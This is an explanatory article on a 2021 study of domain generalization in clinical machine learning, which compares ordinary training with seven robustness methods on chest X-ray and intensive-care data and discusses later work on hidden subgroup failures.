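# Domain generalization in clinical settings: the 2021 study by Zhang, Ghassemi and colleagues

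## Why clinical models fail at new hospitals, and the methods meant to prevent it

In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) tested whether training methods designed to carry over to unseen hospitals do better there than ordinary training. On real chest X-rays, these methods did not consistently do better. On intensive-care records to which the researchers had added artificial misleading signals, some did slightly better, but only when the signals were extreme.

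Haoran Zhang is the study's first author and Marzyeh Ghassemi its last. Both were then at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, an AI research centre in the same city; Ghassemi is now at MIT. Their co-authors were Natalie Dullerud and Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari, who were also at Toronto and Vector, Quaid Morris of the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, and Shalmali Joshi of Harvard.

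Many large clinical models are trained on data from one site, such as the Boston hospital whose intensive-care records make up the widely used MIMIC-III dataset. They do well on new patients from that site but often worse on patients from elsewhere, whose data are out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning they come from a different distribution than the training data. Domain generalization tries to prevent this drop by training a model on several sources at once, so that it works on a new source from which it has seen no data. Each source is called an environment or domain, and can be a hospital, a region or a public dataset.

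### How a model learns the hospital instead of the disease

A chest X-ray contains traces of the hospital where it was taken. Technicians put a metal token in the corner to mark left and right, scanners differ by maker, and hospitals process and compress their images differently. If one hospital has far more pneumonia than another, these traces predict pneumonia. This is a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and the outcome that improves prediction in some environments and makes it worse in others.

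Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, documented a clear case. They gathered 158,323 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Part of the gap arose because the software that labelled Mount Sinai's images from radiologists' reports counted pneumonia even when the radiologist had only raised it as a possibility.

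The usual score in this field is the AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the combined test images from Mount Sinai and the NIH, a rule that ignores the images' content and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image reaches 0.861. A neural network trained on both hospitals reached 0.931, but it scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone, so much of the 0.931 came from telling the hospitals apart. This is easy for a network to do. Another one, trained to identify the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of the images from these two. The metal token helped, though most regions of an image were enough by themselves.

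The pneumonia network scored 0.931 at the hospitals it was trained on and 0.815 in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so its score is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.745 to 0.885), and networks trained on a single hospital scored even lower there (0.725 and 0.756). The drop therefore mainly shows that the score at the training hospitals was inflated. Zech and colleagues found better evidence of actual harm when they drew 10,000 patients from each training hospital and set the pneumonia rates themselves. With a rate of 5% at both, the network scored 0.739 at those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 at those hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana scores are again imprecise, but the network scored lower there with each of the four unbalanced mixtures than with the balanced one.

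The problem can also arise within one hospital. Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network identified which of the two departments an image came from without error. The pneumonia rate was 41.1% in the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department.

### The task in symbols

Write e for an environment. The researcher has labelled examples (x, y) from several training environments, where x might be an X-ray and y a diagnosis. A model f turns x into a prediction, and a loss ℓ measures how wrong the prediction is. The risk in environment e is the expected loss there:

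Rₑ(f) = E[ℓ(f(Xᵉ), Yᵉ)]

The aim is to find the f that makes the worst risk as small as possible:

minimize over f the maximum of Rₑ(f) over all possible environments e

Nobody can compute this maximum, because "all possible" environments include hospitals that contributed no training data. In practice, researchers hold one environment out of training and report how the model performs there. This is a much weaker test than the definition requires, because the model may perform far worse at other hospitals.

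Domain generalization aims to make a model work at a new hospital without training on any data from it. Two related tasks are easier because they use data from that hospital. Fine-tuning, a form of transfer learning, continues training an existing model on labelled examples from the hospital. Unsupervised domain adaptation uses unlabelled examples, such as X-rays that no radiologist has read.

However, a real hospital often has its own data and could simply train a model on them. Zhang and colleagues therefore added two models for comparison, both using ordinary training and data from the test environment, which the other models do not train on. The local model, which the paper calls OracleID, trains on the test environment's own training data. The pooled model, called OracleMerged, trains on data from all environments, including the test environment. How much these models outperform ordinary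 training on the other hospitals gives a rough measure of how different the test hospital is. If they do not outperform it, there is little for domain generalization to improve.

### Ordinary training and seven alternatives

The study compared eight methods, including ordinary training. All eight work on any kind of data, including tables, time series and images.

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization (ERM). It pools all the data and minimizes the average error over the N examples:

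(1/N) Σₑ Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢᵉ), yᵢᵉ)

The formula takes no account of where an example came from, so a hospital with ten times the patients has ten times the weight.

Group distributionally robust optimization (GroupDRO) minimizes the loss of whichever training environment is currently worst:

max over training environments e of Rₑ(f)

Variance risk extrapolation (VREx), from Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)*, keeps the average but adds a charge for unequal risks across the m training environments:

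mean of R₁(f), …, Rₘ(f) + λ · Var(R₁(f), …, Rₘ(f))

The number λ sets how heavy the charge is. Some accounts, among them *Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in mechanics* (2022), write a sum in place of the mean, which only rescales λ. Risk variance penalization (RVP) is the same idea with the standard deviation in place of the variance:

mean of R₁(f), …, Rₘ(f) + λ · √Var(R₁(f), …, Rₘ(f))

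An example with two equally large hospitals shows how these choices differ. Model A has a loss (lower is better) of 0.2 at one hospital and 0.6 at the other, while model B has a loss of 0.45 at both.

| Objective | Model A | Model B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.40 | 0.45 | A |
| GroupDRO | 0.60 | 0.45 | B |
| VREx, λ = 1 | 0.44 | 0.45 | A |
| VREx, λ = 2 | 0.48 | 0.45 | B |
| RVP, λ = 1 | 0.60 | 0.45 | B |

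Model A's losses each lie 0.2 from their mean, so their variance is 0.04 and their standard deviation is 0.2. VREx switches from A to B at λ = 1.25, and RVP switches at λ = 0.25. B's loss is 0.25 higher than A's at the first hospital and 0.15 lower at the second. Whether that trade helps at a third hospital depends on why A did badly at the second. If A relied on a misleading signal, B is probably the safer model, but if the second hospital's patients are harder to diagnose, B sacrifices accuracy with no benefit. The formulas contain only the losses, so they cannot distinguish these cases.

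The "extrapolation" in VREx's name comes from an earlier step in its derivation. GroupDRO's worst case is the largest weighted average of the risks when the weights are zero or more and sum to one. Risk extrapolation also allows negative weights, down to some limit. With weights of −1 on the first hospital and 2 on the second, model A's weighted risk is 2 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.0, while B's stays at 0.45. These weights represent an imagined hospital that differs from the first in the same direction as the second does, but twice as far. Krueger and his co-authors switched to the variance of the risks because it made the optimization smoother.

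Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, looks inside the model. It splits f into a representation Φ, which turns raw data into features, and a classifier w, which turns features into a prediction. With the definition of an invariant predictor that Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020) set out in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, the problem is:

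minimize Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, subject to w ∈ argmin over w′ of Rₑ(w′∘Φ) for every training environment e

This means that the same classifier has to be the best possible in every environment. Suppose a portable scanner is a strong sign of pneumonia at one hospital, where only the sickest patients get one, and a weak sign at another, where portable scans are routine. If Φ includes the type of scanner, the best weight on it differs between the hospitals and no single w is optimal at both, so Φ has to leave it out.

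Read strictly, this constraint does not prevent a classifier from relying on a hospital's token, as in the X-ray case above. If the token appears on every image from one hospital and on none from the other, a single flexible classifier can be optimal at both by assuming a high rate of pneumonia where the token is present and a low rate where it is absent.

IRM is also hard to carry out because it nests one optimization problem inside another. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) describes this nested problem as generally infeasible to solve directly. Practical versions replace the constraint with a penalty, again with a weight λ. The main theorem, which extends the invariance from the training environments to all environments, covers linear models and requires sufficiently diverse training environments. The neural networks that read X-rays are not linear, and three or four hospitals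 may not be diverse enough.

Deep correlation alignment (CORAL) began as a method for domain adaptation. It pushes the features to have the same mean μ and the same covariance matrix C in every environment. Up to constants, it minimizes:

mean of R₁(f), …, Rₘ(f) + λ · Σ over pairs i < j of (‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖² + ‖Cᵢ − Cⱼ‖²)

CORAL penalizes the metal token, whose average differs sharply between hospitals, but it also penalizes features that reflect actual disease. If a third of the patients at one hospital have pneumonia and one in a hundred at another, a feature that accurately tracks pneumonia should have different averages at the two hospitals.

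Inter-environmental gradient alignment (IGA) is designed to learn a representation of patient data that makes knowing the patient's hospital unnecessary for prediction. It tries to align the gradients, which are the directions in which each environment's data would move the model's parameters. Meta-learning for domain generalization (MLDG) simulates testing in a new environment. At each training step, it sets aside some training environments, updates the model on the others, and favours updates that also lower the loss on those set aside.

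Model selection means choosing among trained models and settings, including λ, by their scores on held-out data. This is difficult in domain generalization because the data needed to choose well come from the new hospital, which is supposed to remain unseen. Model selection also makes results harder to interpret, because the penalty methods are close to ERM when λ is zero, and a method can therefore tie with ERM just because the selected λ was zero.

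### The evidence by early 2021

Most new methods had become known for their results on Colored MNIST, an artificial variant of a standard set of handwritten digits. The task is to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. A quarter of the labels are flipped at random, so the shape of the digit predicts the label with at most 75% accuracy. The digits are then coloured so that colour agrees with the label for 80% of the images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment. A model that relies on colour is therefore more accurate than one that relies on shape in both training environments, but gets 90% of the test images wrong. IRM and its successors did much better than ERM on this dataset.

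Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) then ran a larger comparison in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, testing nine algorithms on seven image datasets in a common testbed they built, called DomainBed. Carefully implemented ERM performed as well as the best methods on all seven datasets. For the conference version, which kept the same title, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) expanded the comparison to fourteen algorithms, including ERM, and trained 58,000 models. When they selected models using held-out data from the training environments, ERM averaged 66.6% accuracy and the best method, CORAL, averaged 67.5%.

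Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that no algorithm beats ERM by more than one point, however models are selected. But in their own results, CORAL beat ERM by 1.8 points on average (65.0% against 63.2%) when they selected models by leaving out one training environment at a time. However, they report that no improvement over ERM was statistically significant.

DomainBed also attributes much of the success on Colored MNIST to how models were selected. Averaged over the dataset's environments, IRM scored 52.0% and ERM 51.5% with models selected on data from the training environments. With models selected on data from the test environment, IRM rose to 67.7% and ERM only to 57.8%. Most papers that proposed new methods had used the test environment for selection, even though domain generalization is supposed to work without data from it. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in their own Colored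 MNIST runs.

The other comparison, *WILDS*, included data from real hospitals. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) collected seven datasets with shifts that occur in practice, such as between camera traps in different places or satellite images from different years, and tested IRM and CORAL on them. Their medical dataset has about 450,000 small patches from 50 lymph-node slides, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. The model has to decide whether a patch contains tumour tissue, and half of them do. Three hospitals supplied the training data, and a fourth supplied the data for model selection. The fifth, whose slides looked least like the others, was used for testing.

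| Method | Accuracy at the selection hospital | Accuracy at the test hospital (standard deviation over ten runs) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.3% | 73.3% (9.9) |
| CORAL | 86.3% | 59.2% (15.1) |
| IRM | 86.2% | 60.9% (15.3) |

CORAL and IRM were slightly more accurate than ERM at the fourth hospital but far less accurate at the fifth, so results at one unseen hospital did not reliably predict results at the next. This happened even though the search had selected the lowest penalty weights available. Because the runs vary so much, the deficits are only a little over two standard errors, and they come from a single test hospital. This is decent evidence that the methods did not help, but weaker evidence that they do harm in general. Adding a little data from the test hospital was far more effective. When Koh and colleagues moved one of that hospital's ten slides into the training set, ERM's accuracy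 on the other nine rose from 74.1% to 90.4%.

These methods had seen little testing on medical data. WILDS had tried two of them on one kind of medical image. Zhang and colleagues found only two other tests on health data, both on pneumonia in chest X-rays. In one, a variant of IRM brought marginal gains across four datasets. In the other, the training and test hospitals overlapped, so it hardly tested domain generalization. The large benchmarks contained no patient time series, such as hourly vital signs and lab values from intensive care, and few compared the methods with a model trained on the target's own data. There was also no intermediate test between Colored MNIST, which has a single misleading signal planted in it, and real data, where nobody knows which signals mislead. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had named medical imaging across hospitals as a more realistic test than classifying cartoons.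 Zhang and colleagues ran all eight methods on four public X-ray datasets, three American and one Spanish, and on eICU, a public database of intensive-care stays at more than 200 US hospitals.

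## Tests on real differences between hospitals and regions

Zhang and colleagues divided the X-rays and the intensive-care records into environments, which are public datasets for the X-rays and regions of the United States, each with many hospitals, for the intensive-care records in eICU. For both types of data, they trained models on two or three environments, used another to select models, and tested the final models on one more.

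| Data | Role | Environment | Size | Deaths (eICU) or pneumonia (X-rays) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU | Training | Midwest, 69 hospitals | 10,985 patients | 9.43% |
| eICU | Training | West, 41 hospitals | 4,527 patients | 14.42% |
| eICU | Training | Northeast, 13 hospitals | 2,495 patients | 13.19% |
| eICU | Validation | No recorded region, 25 hospitals | 1,846 patients | 12.68% |
| eICU | Test | South, 52 hospitals | 10,827 patients | 11.74% |
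| X-rays | Training | MIMIC-CXR, Boston | 249,995 images | 7.37% |
| X-rays | Training | CheXpert, Stanford | 191,229 images | 2.45% |
| X-rays | Validation | Chest-Xray8, NIH, Bethesda | 112,120 images | 1.28% |
| X-rays | Test | PadChest, Alicante, Spain | 99,934 images | 4.90% |

### Models, settings and yardsticks

The eICU task is to predict from the first 48 hours of data whether a patient will die in hospital. The researchers excluded anyone who died within those 48 hours and used only each patient's first stay, leaving 30,680 adults. The model's inputs are 14 hourly series, such as heart rate, oxygen saturation and glucose, and five fixed facts: age, gender, height, weight and admission diagnosis. A gated recurrent network processes the hours in order, updating a summary of the data as it goes. The researchers chose the South as the test region because its patients looked the most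 distinct. African Americans make up 20.8% of patients there, compared with 8.3% in the Midwest and less than 3% in the West and Northeast.

For the X-rays, the researchers used DenseNet-121, an image network pretrained on ordinary photographs. They trained it to detect pneumonia and, as a separate task, to predict eight labels at once, including pneumonia, an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs and "no finding". PadChest is the only one of the four datasets from outside the United States, and in earlier work it had been the hardest to transfer a model to.

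For each method, the researchers tried ten random settings of the learning rate and the method's own parameters, such as the penalty weight λ, and kept the model with the highest AUROC. They repeated the whole procedure five times and reported the mean and standard deviation across the five selected models. They compared two ways of selecting the best model. The first used held-out patients from the training environments. Any developer has such data, but a model can do well on it and still fail elsewhere. The second used the validation environment, which tests the model on an unfamiliar source, though the results may not carry over to the test environment.

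Zhang and colleagues treat the scores of the local and pooled models as an informal upper bound on how well a method could do. The bound is rough because a local model can use spurious correlations that hold only at its own site, so part of its lead may be unattainable for any model that transfers. But if the site has little data, the local model may be weaker than one trained elsewhere.

### What happened on the X-rays

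These are the AUROCs at the test site when the researchers selected models on the training environments, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Method | Pneumonia | Eight labels | Death in hospital (eICU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local model | 0.841 (0.022) | 0.894 (0.006) | 0.852 (0.009) |
| Pooled model | 0.812 (0.020) | 0.900 (0.004) | 0.878 (0.010) |
| ERM | 0.718 (0.053) | 0.862 (0.007) | 0.879 (0.015) |
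| GroupDRO | 0.725 (0.048) | 0.856 (0.004) | 0.856 (0.012) |
| IRM | 0.711 (0.076) | 0.857 (0.019) | 0.870 (0.011) |
| VREx | 0.719 (0.029) | 0.846 (0.006) | 0.873 (0.018) |
| RVP | 0.727 (0.026) | 0.847 (0.019) | 0.866 (0.014) |
| IGA | 0.639 (0.051) | 0.794 (0.028) | 0.873 (0.007) |
| CORAL | 0.756 (0.007) | 0.855 (0.010) | 0.870 (0.020) |
| MLDG | 0.600 (0.035) | 0.803 (0.009) | 0.876 (0.013) |

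On pneumonia, ERM scored 0.123 below the local model, which left plenty of room for improvement. CORAL closed about 31% of that gap. Its lead of 0.038 over ERM is smaller than ERM's standard deviation and, with five runs, about 1.6 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance. CORAL's scores varied much less than ERM's across the five runs. That consistency would be useful to a hospital, which gets one model rather than the average of five, but five runs are too few to rely on it.

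On the eight labels, no alternative beat ERM. IRM came closest at 0.857, VREx was clearly worse, and IGA and MLDG scored about six points lower than ERM. MLDG's failure on both X-ray tasks may be due to having only two training environments, since it can then only learn from one hospital and check the result on the other.

Selecting models on the validation environment changed the ranking of the methods but improved scores little. CORAL again led ERM on pneumonia by 0.038 (0.735 against 0.697). On the eight labels, GroupDRO now beat ERM, 0.860 to 0.845, but only because ERM had dropped from 0.862, which is still the best eight-label score under either selection rule.

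Unreliable labels in the validation data could be one reason for ERM's drop. Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020), in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, compared the original NIH labels with new labels that other teams had given the same images. For pneumonia, agreement was as low as 10% on the F1 score, which is 100% when two sets of labels match perfectly. Label noise therefore partly determines which pneumonia model is selected on the NIH data.

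Cohen and colleagues trained networks on several public X-ray datasets, including these four, and found that some findings transferred well, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, while others transferred badly or erratically. They argue that they would not expect this split if hospitals differed only in how their images look. They conclude that the meaning of the labels varies from place to place, because radiologists disagree, belong to different schools and differ in what they think is worth reporting. This would also explain why ERM trailed the local model by much less on the eight labels than on pneumonia, since the eight include several of the findings that transfer well.

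If they are right, the methods could not fully solve the task. The methods look for a relation between image and label that holds in every training environment, and no such relation will fit a new hospital that uses the word "pneumonia" differently. The choice of training data made this worse. Rafferty and Rajan (2025) describe in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* how the same software labelled both MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert from English reports. PadChest's labels come from Spanish reports, and people reviewed only 27% of those. A quirk of the shared software looks stable across the two training environments, so no invariance penalty will remove it.

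The images differ too. Rafferty and Rajan trained a network to identify which dataset an X-ray came from, and it was almost always right. The PadChest scores don't distinguish the effect of the images from that of the labels.

### Why the intensive-care test cannot decide the question

On eICU, ERM scored 0.879 on patients from the South after training only on the other three regions. The pooled model, which also trained on Southern patients, scored 0.878, and the local model, which trained only on Southern patients, scored 0.852. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the South was probably not OOD, and that it would be unfair to judge the methods on this result. The local model most likely scored lower because it had less training data, as the South has fewer than 11,000 patients and the other three regions have about 18,000 in total.

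This is not very surprising in hindsight. The South's racial make-up is unusual, but its average age and death rate are within the range of the training regions, and a low oxygen saturation means much the same in Atlanta as in Chicago. Grouping hospitals by region also averages out many of the differences between them. Holding out single hospitals with unusual patients or equipment might have been a harder test.

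The researchers did find with these data that strong penalties significantly lowered performance in the South. For the methods with a penalty weight λ, they raised λ step by step, from values so small that the method amounts to ERM to values that force the model to treat the regions alike. Performance was best at the ERM end, probably because a penalty makes the model discard features whose link with death varies a little between regions, even though those features would help if the new region resembles the old ones.

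Applying a domain generalization method as a precaution can reduce accuracy where there was no problem to guard against.

### How much weight the X-ray result can bear

The result comes from two training hospitals and one test site. Two hospitals are very few for methods meant to learn what stays constant between hospitals. VREx, for instance, has to estimate a variance from two numbers. PadChest differs from the training data in country, language, labelling and patients all at once, and the methods might have ranked differently at another test site. Ten random hyperparameter settings are also few for methods that are sensitive to λ. This gives ERM an advantage, especially over the methods with the most hyperparameters. The study is therefore good evidence that a developer with a few public datasets and an ordinary budget should not expect gains from these methods, but much weaker evidence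 that the methods could never work.

The study also tested only methods available in 2021. A more recent method, *CIV-DG* (Bai, Su and Nie, 2026), divides patients into groups by age and gender and trains the model so that, within each group, its errors do not depend on the hospital. Bai, Su and Nie tested it on three American X-ray datasets, holding out one at a time, and report an AUROC of 0.842, compared with 0.801 for ERM, with standard deviations of 0.002 and 0.004.

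That gain is about the size of CORAL's lead on pneumonia in the 2021 study and much steadier, but the method's inventors measured it against their own ERM baseline. MedCLIP, the pretrained medical model they built their X-ray system on, scored 0.812 in the same comparison, so the baseline was not hard to beat. The method's theory also requires that the hospital has no direct influence on the label, but evidence from Cohen and colleagues suggests that it does.

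### Should a hospital train on its own data?

Zhang and colleagues suggest that hospitals consider a local model, since it beat the domain generalization methods in almost all of their cases. Most of those cases are experiments with artificial signals, which a local model can exploit. On the real data, the local model was well ahead on the X-rays but behind all eight methods on eICU in the table above. PadChest is also a very large collection for one hospital, and a clinic with a few hundred labelled images is unlikely to do as well.

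Cohen and colleagues had argued the opposite a year earlier, advising against tuning models to local data. In their tests, too, models did better when their training data included the test site, but the researchers attributed this to the models picking up local biases, "which may not match the reality in the images".

Whether 0.841 is a fair score depends on what the model is for. It is fair if the model should predict what the hospital's own radiologists would write, since learning their habits is then part of the job. But if the model should find the patients who have pneumonia, some of the local model's lead over ERM may be illusory, because the same habits shaped both its training labels and its test labels. An AUROC computed from those labels can't show how much of the lead is real. That would take a fresh reading by independent radiologists, or data on what happened to the patients.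 Later work on patient records provides more evidence about local training where the outcome is less open to interpretation.

### What one average score can hide

Each score so far summarizes all the patients at a test site in one number. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied what such a number can hide. The work comes from Ghassemi's group at MIT, and Haoran Zhang is again an author.

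Salaudeen and colleagues start from a pattern called accuracy on the line, in which models that are more accurate on data like their training data are usually also more accurate on new data. Researchers have often taken this as a sign that spurious correlations rarely do harm in practice, since a model that relied on them would do better on familiar data but worse on new data. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022) had already found the reverse pattern on several datasets, including the Dutch lymph-node slides. Salaudeen and colleagues asked whether the reverse can also occur within parts of a dataset when accuracy on the line holds for the dataset as a whole.

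For the X-rays, they trained 1,800 networks of many designs to tell images with any abnormal finding from images with none. The training sites were CheXpert, Chest-Xray8, PadChest and a fourth dataset, VinDr-CXR. The new site was MIMIC-CXR, with 71,433 images. Their procedure, OODSelect, then works as follows:

1. Measure each model's accuracy on held-out images from the training sites.
2. Record for every model and every image from the new site whether the model got it right.
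3. Fix a number S of images to select, and give each image j a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1.
4. Compute each model's accuracy on the weighted images, and correlate it across models with the accuracy from step 1.
5. Adjust the weights by gradient descent to make this correlation as low as possible while keeping their sum near S.

In symbols, with a for the models' accuracies at the training sites and b(s) for their accuracies on the weighted images, both on a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%, the last step is:

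minimize corr(a, b(s)) + c · (S − Σⱼ sⱼ)² over s

The constant c sets how strictly the search keeps to the chosen size.

Over all 71,433 images, the correlation between models' accuracy at the training sites and at the new site was 0.86, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. On a selected subset of 55,000 images (77%), the correlation was −0.60, so models that were more accurate at the training sites tended to do worse on most of the new site's images.

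The researchers searched for this subset among 71,433 images, and a search over that many may well find a subset that produces any desired correlation. Their main safeguard was to use 60% of the models to search for the subset, another 20% to tune the search, and the remaining 20% to measure the correlation. The correlation was still negative in that last group. It was also negative, though somewhat weaker, when the models used in the search and those used in the final test came from different families of network. The subset therefore doesn't just reflect quirks of the particular models used to find it.

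They also compared it with random subsets and with the images that the most models got wrong. The appendix gives the correlations for each size:

| Images selected | OODSelect | Random | Most misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.93 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| 7,500 | −0.98 | 0.84 | −0.44 |
| 30,000 | −0.99 | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| 50,000 | −0.83 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 55,000 | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 60,000 | −0.02 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

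Random subsets behave like the full dataset. Salaudeen and colleagues say that the hardest images have a correlation near zero, which would show that OODSelect finds something other than difficulty, but this is true only for some subset sizes. The correlation is moderately negative for the hardest 7,500 images, and the hardest 55,000 make up most of the data and behave like it. Still, difficulty cannot explain a correlation of −0.98. The finding is firmer for subsets of up to 50,000 images, because for OODSelect's 55,000 images the main text gives a correlation of −0.60 and the appendix gives −0.46.

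A difference in thresholds probably does not explain the result either. If the better models called more images abnormal at the new site, they would do worse on the normal ones, and OODSelect could select those. But 39% of the selected images are normal, almost the same as the 38% in the full set. For the X-rays, the result also holds with rank correlations, which a few outlying models cannot distort. For one of the two lymph-node hospitals, however, a subset of 60,000 images has an ordinary correlation of −0.62 but a rank correlation of +0.28.

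The controls do not show how much harm is involved. A correlation measures how consistent a trend is, so the better models could be losing one percentage point of accuracy on the subset or ten. The loss has a limit, because for the average to rise while accuracy on 77% of the images falls, the gain per image on the other 23% has to be more than three times the loss. It is also unclear which patients are affected. The researchers report that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged mediastinum (the middle of the chest). But a label for less common pleural conditions was only seven percentage points more frequent in the subset than in the full dataset, which is too small a difference for a hospital to identify the affected patients.

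Ghassemi put the finding more strongly in January 2026. *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, an MIT News article (Jarvis, 2026), quotes her as saying that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The low figure comes from a dataset of photographs and drawings, and the high figure from the X-rays. "Worse" would be safer than "worst", because a negative correlation across models does not mean that the top model comes last.

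Salaudeen and colleagues compared a large population of models but did not retest CORAL, IRM or the other methods from the 2021 study. Their result still casts doubt on how that study chose its models. It selected those that performed well in the training environments, and on much of MIMIC-CXR such models did worse. The result also makes ties in the 2021 study harder to interpret, because two methods with the same AUROC on PadChest may be wrong for different patients.

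## Tests with artificial shifts added to the data

Nobody knows which signals mislead a model in real data, so Zhang and colleagues also added misleading signals of known strength. Most of these tests use the intensive-care records. ERM did as well as the pooled model in the South on the unaltered records, so a much lower score on the altered records must come from the added signal.

### The four alterations

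The corrupted label is an extra feature in each patient's record, a copy of the outcome (died or survived) that is flipped at random with a probability that depends on the region. It represents a strong local correlation that does not hold elsewhere, as when staff at some hospitals tick a checkbox mainly for dying patients and staff at others use it for something else.

The researchers add correlated noise to an existing feature, the patient's weight at admission. The noise is a random number from a normal distribution with mean λ·y and standard deviation 0.5, where y is +1 for patients who died and −1 for survivors. When λ is positive, patients who died appear heavier on average than they were. Something similar could happen if the sickest patients had more extreme values of some measurement only at certain hospitals.

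To create the two biased samples, the researchers drop patients at random until the death rates for men and women reach preset values, which differ by region. One version leaves gender out of the model's inputs and the other includes it. A real hospital could have such a bias if it admitted men only when they were very ill.

| Alteration | Three training regions | Validation region | South (test) |
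|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted label: chance that the copy is wrong | β − 0.1, β, β + 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Correlated noise: λ | β − δ, β, β + δ | 0 | −1 |
| Biased sampling: death rate of men / women | 80% / 5%, 70% / 10%, 60% / 15% | 30% / 30% | 10% / 50% |

In nearly every setting, the signal points one way in the training regions, disappears in the validation region and reverses in the South. On the X-rays, the researchers ran only the gender tests, with less extreme rates. Pneumonia is more common among men than women in the training data (20% versus 2% in Boston, 10% versus 3% at Stanford) and equally common in both in the Spanish test data, so the signal disappears there but does not reverse.

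### A corrupted copy of the outcome

With β = 0.1, the copy agrees with the outcome for 100%, 90% and 80% of patients in the three training regions, but for only 10% in the South. A model that used only the copy would have an AUROC of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8 in those regions and 0.1 in the South. A model that uses all the real clinical data has an AUROC of about 0.88.

| β | Models selected on | ERM | IRM | Best alternative to ERM |
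|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Training regions | 0.305 | 0.347 | 0.400 (IGA) |
| 0.3 | Training regions | 0.694 | 0.704 | 0.726 (IGA) |
| 0.5 | Training regions | 0.865 | 0.862 | 0.872 (CORAL) |
| 0.1 | Validation region | 0.678 | 0.733 | 0.733 (IRM) |
| 0.3 | Validation region | 0.697 | 0.748 | 0.757 (IGA) |
| 0.5 | Validation region | 0.865 | 0.868 | 0.868 (IRM) |

At β = 0.1, ERM has an AUROC of 0.305, so it usually ranks patients who died below patients who survived. Zhang and colleagues describe ERM in such cases as completely reliant on the false signal, but 0.305 is well above 0.1, so it still learned something from the real data. IGA reached 0.400 and RVP 0.399. With five runs each, these leads over ERM are about three to four standard errors, so they are probably real. They are of little use, though, because an AUROC of 0.400 is worse than chance and far below the 0.88 of a model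 trained without the copy.

At β = 0.5, the copy is right for 60%, 50% and 40% of patients in the training regions, so it is nearly uninformative, and no method gains anything.

How the researchers selected models mattered much more than which method they used. The copy is right half the time in the validation region, so a model that depends on it does badly there. Selecting on that region raised ERM from 0.305 to 0.678 and IRM from 0.347 to 0.733, while switching from ERM to the best alternative had gained only 0.095. ERM has no penalty weight to tune, and its ten candidates differed in learning rate, data split and starting weights, and perhaps in when training stopped. Some ordinary training runs must therefore have relied on the copy much less than others, and selecting on the training regions misses those runs.

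The researchers set the validation region's flip rate between those of the training regions and the South, and they say the improvement was to be expected. A developer who doesn't know what the false signal is can't deliberately pick an environment without it.

### Noise in the patient's weight, and the value of varied data

The paper's description of the noise test gives δ, the spread between training regions, as 0.1 and 0.5, but its results table lists 0.5 and 1.0. The scores below follow the results table and are for models selected on the training regions.

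| β | δ | λ in the training regions | ERM | Best alternative to ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5, 1, 1.5 | 0.388 | 0.440 (CORAL) |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0, 1, 2 | 0.556 | 0.655 (RVP) |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5, 2, 2.5 | 0.209 | 0.234 (CORAL) |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.244 | 0.281 (MLDG) |

For both values of β, all eight methods scored higher with the larger spread. With selection on the validation region, all eight again improved at β = 1, but only five did at β = 2, where the scores vary a lot between runs.

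Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger differences between regions make the false signal easier to detect, because relying on it then increases training loss more. That is plausible, but ERM ignores regions and still gained 0.168 at β = 1, about as much as most of the other methods. At β = 1 and δ = 1, one training region has λ = 0, so the noise there has no link to the outcome. With λ between 1 and 3, the spread is just as wide, but every region has the false signal, and ERM gained only 0.035. Whether the signal fails in at least one region seems to matter more than how much the regions differ.

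Results on Colored MNIST support the same conclusion. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) adds a fourth environment to the usual three. When colour in the added environment correlates with the label in the same direction as in the usual training environments, accuracy in the worst environment remains far below typical accuracy. When the correlation is reversed, as in the usual test environment, the gap is small.

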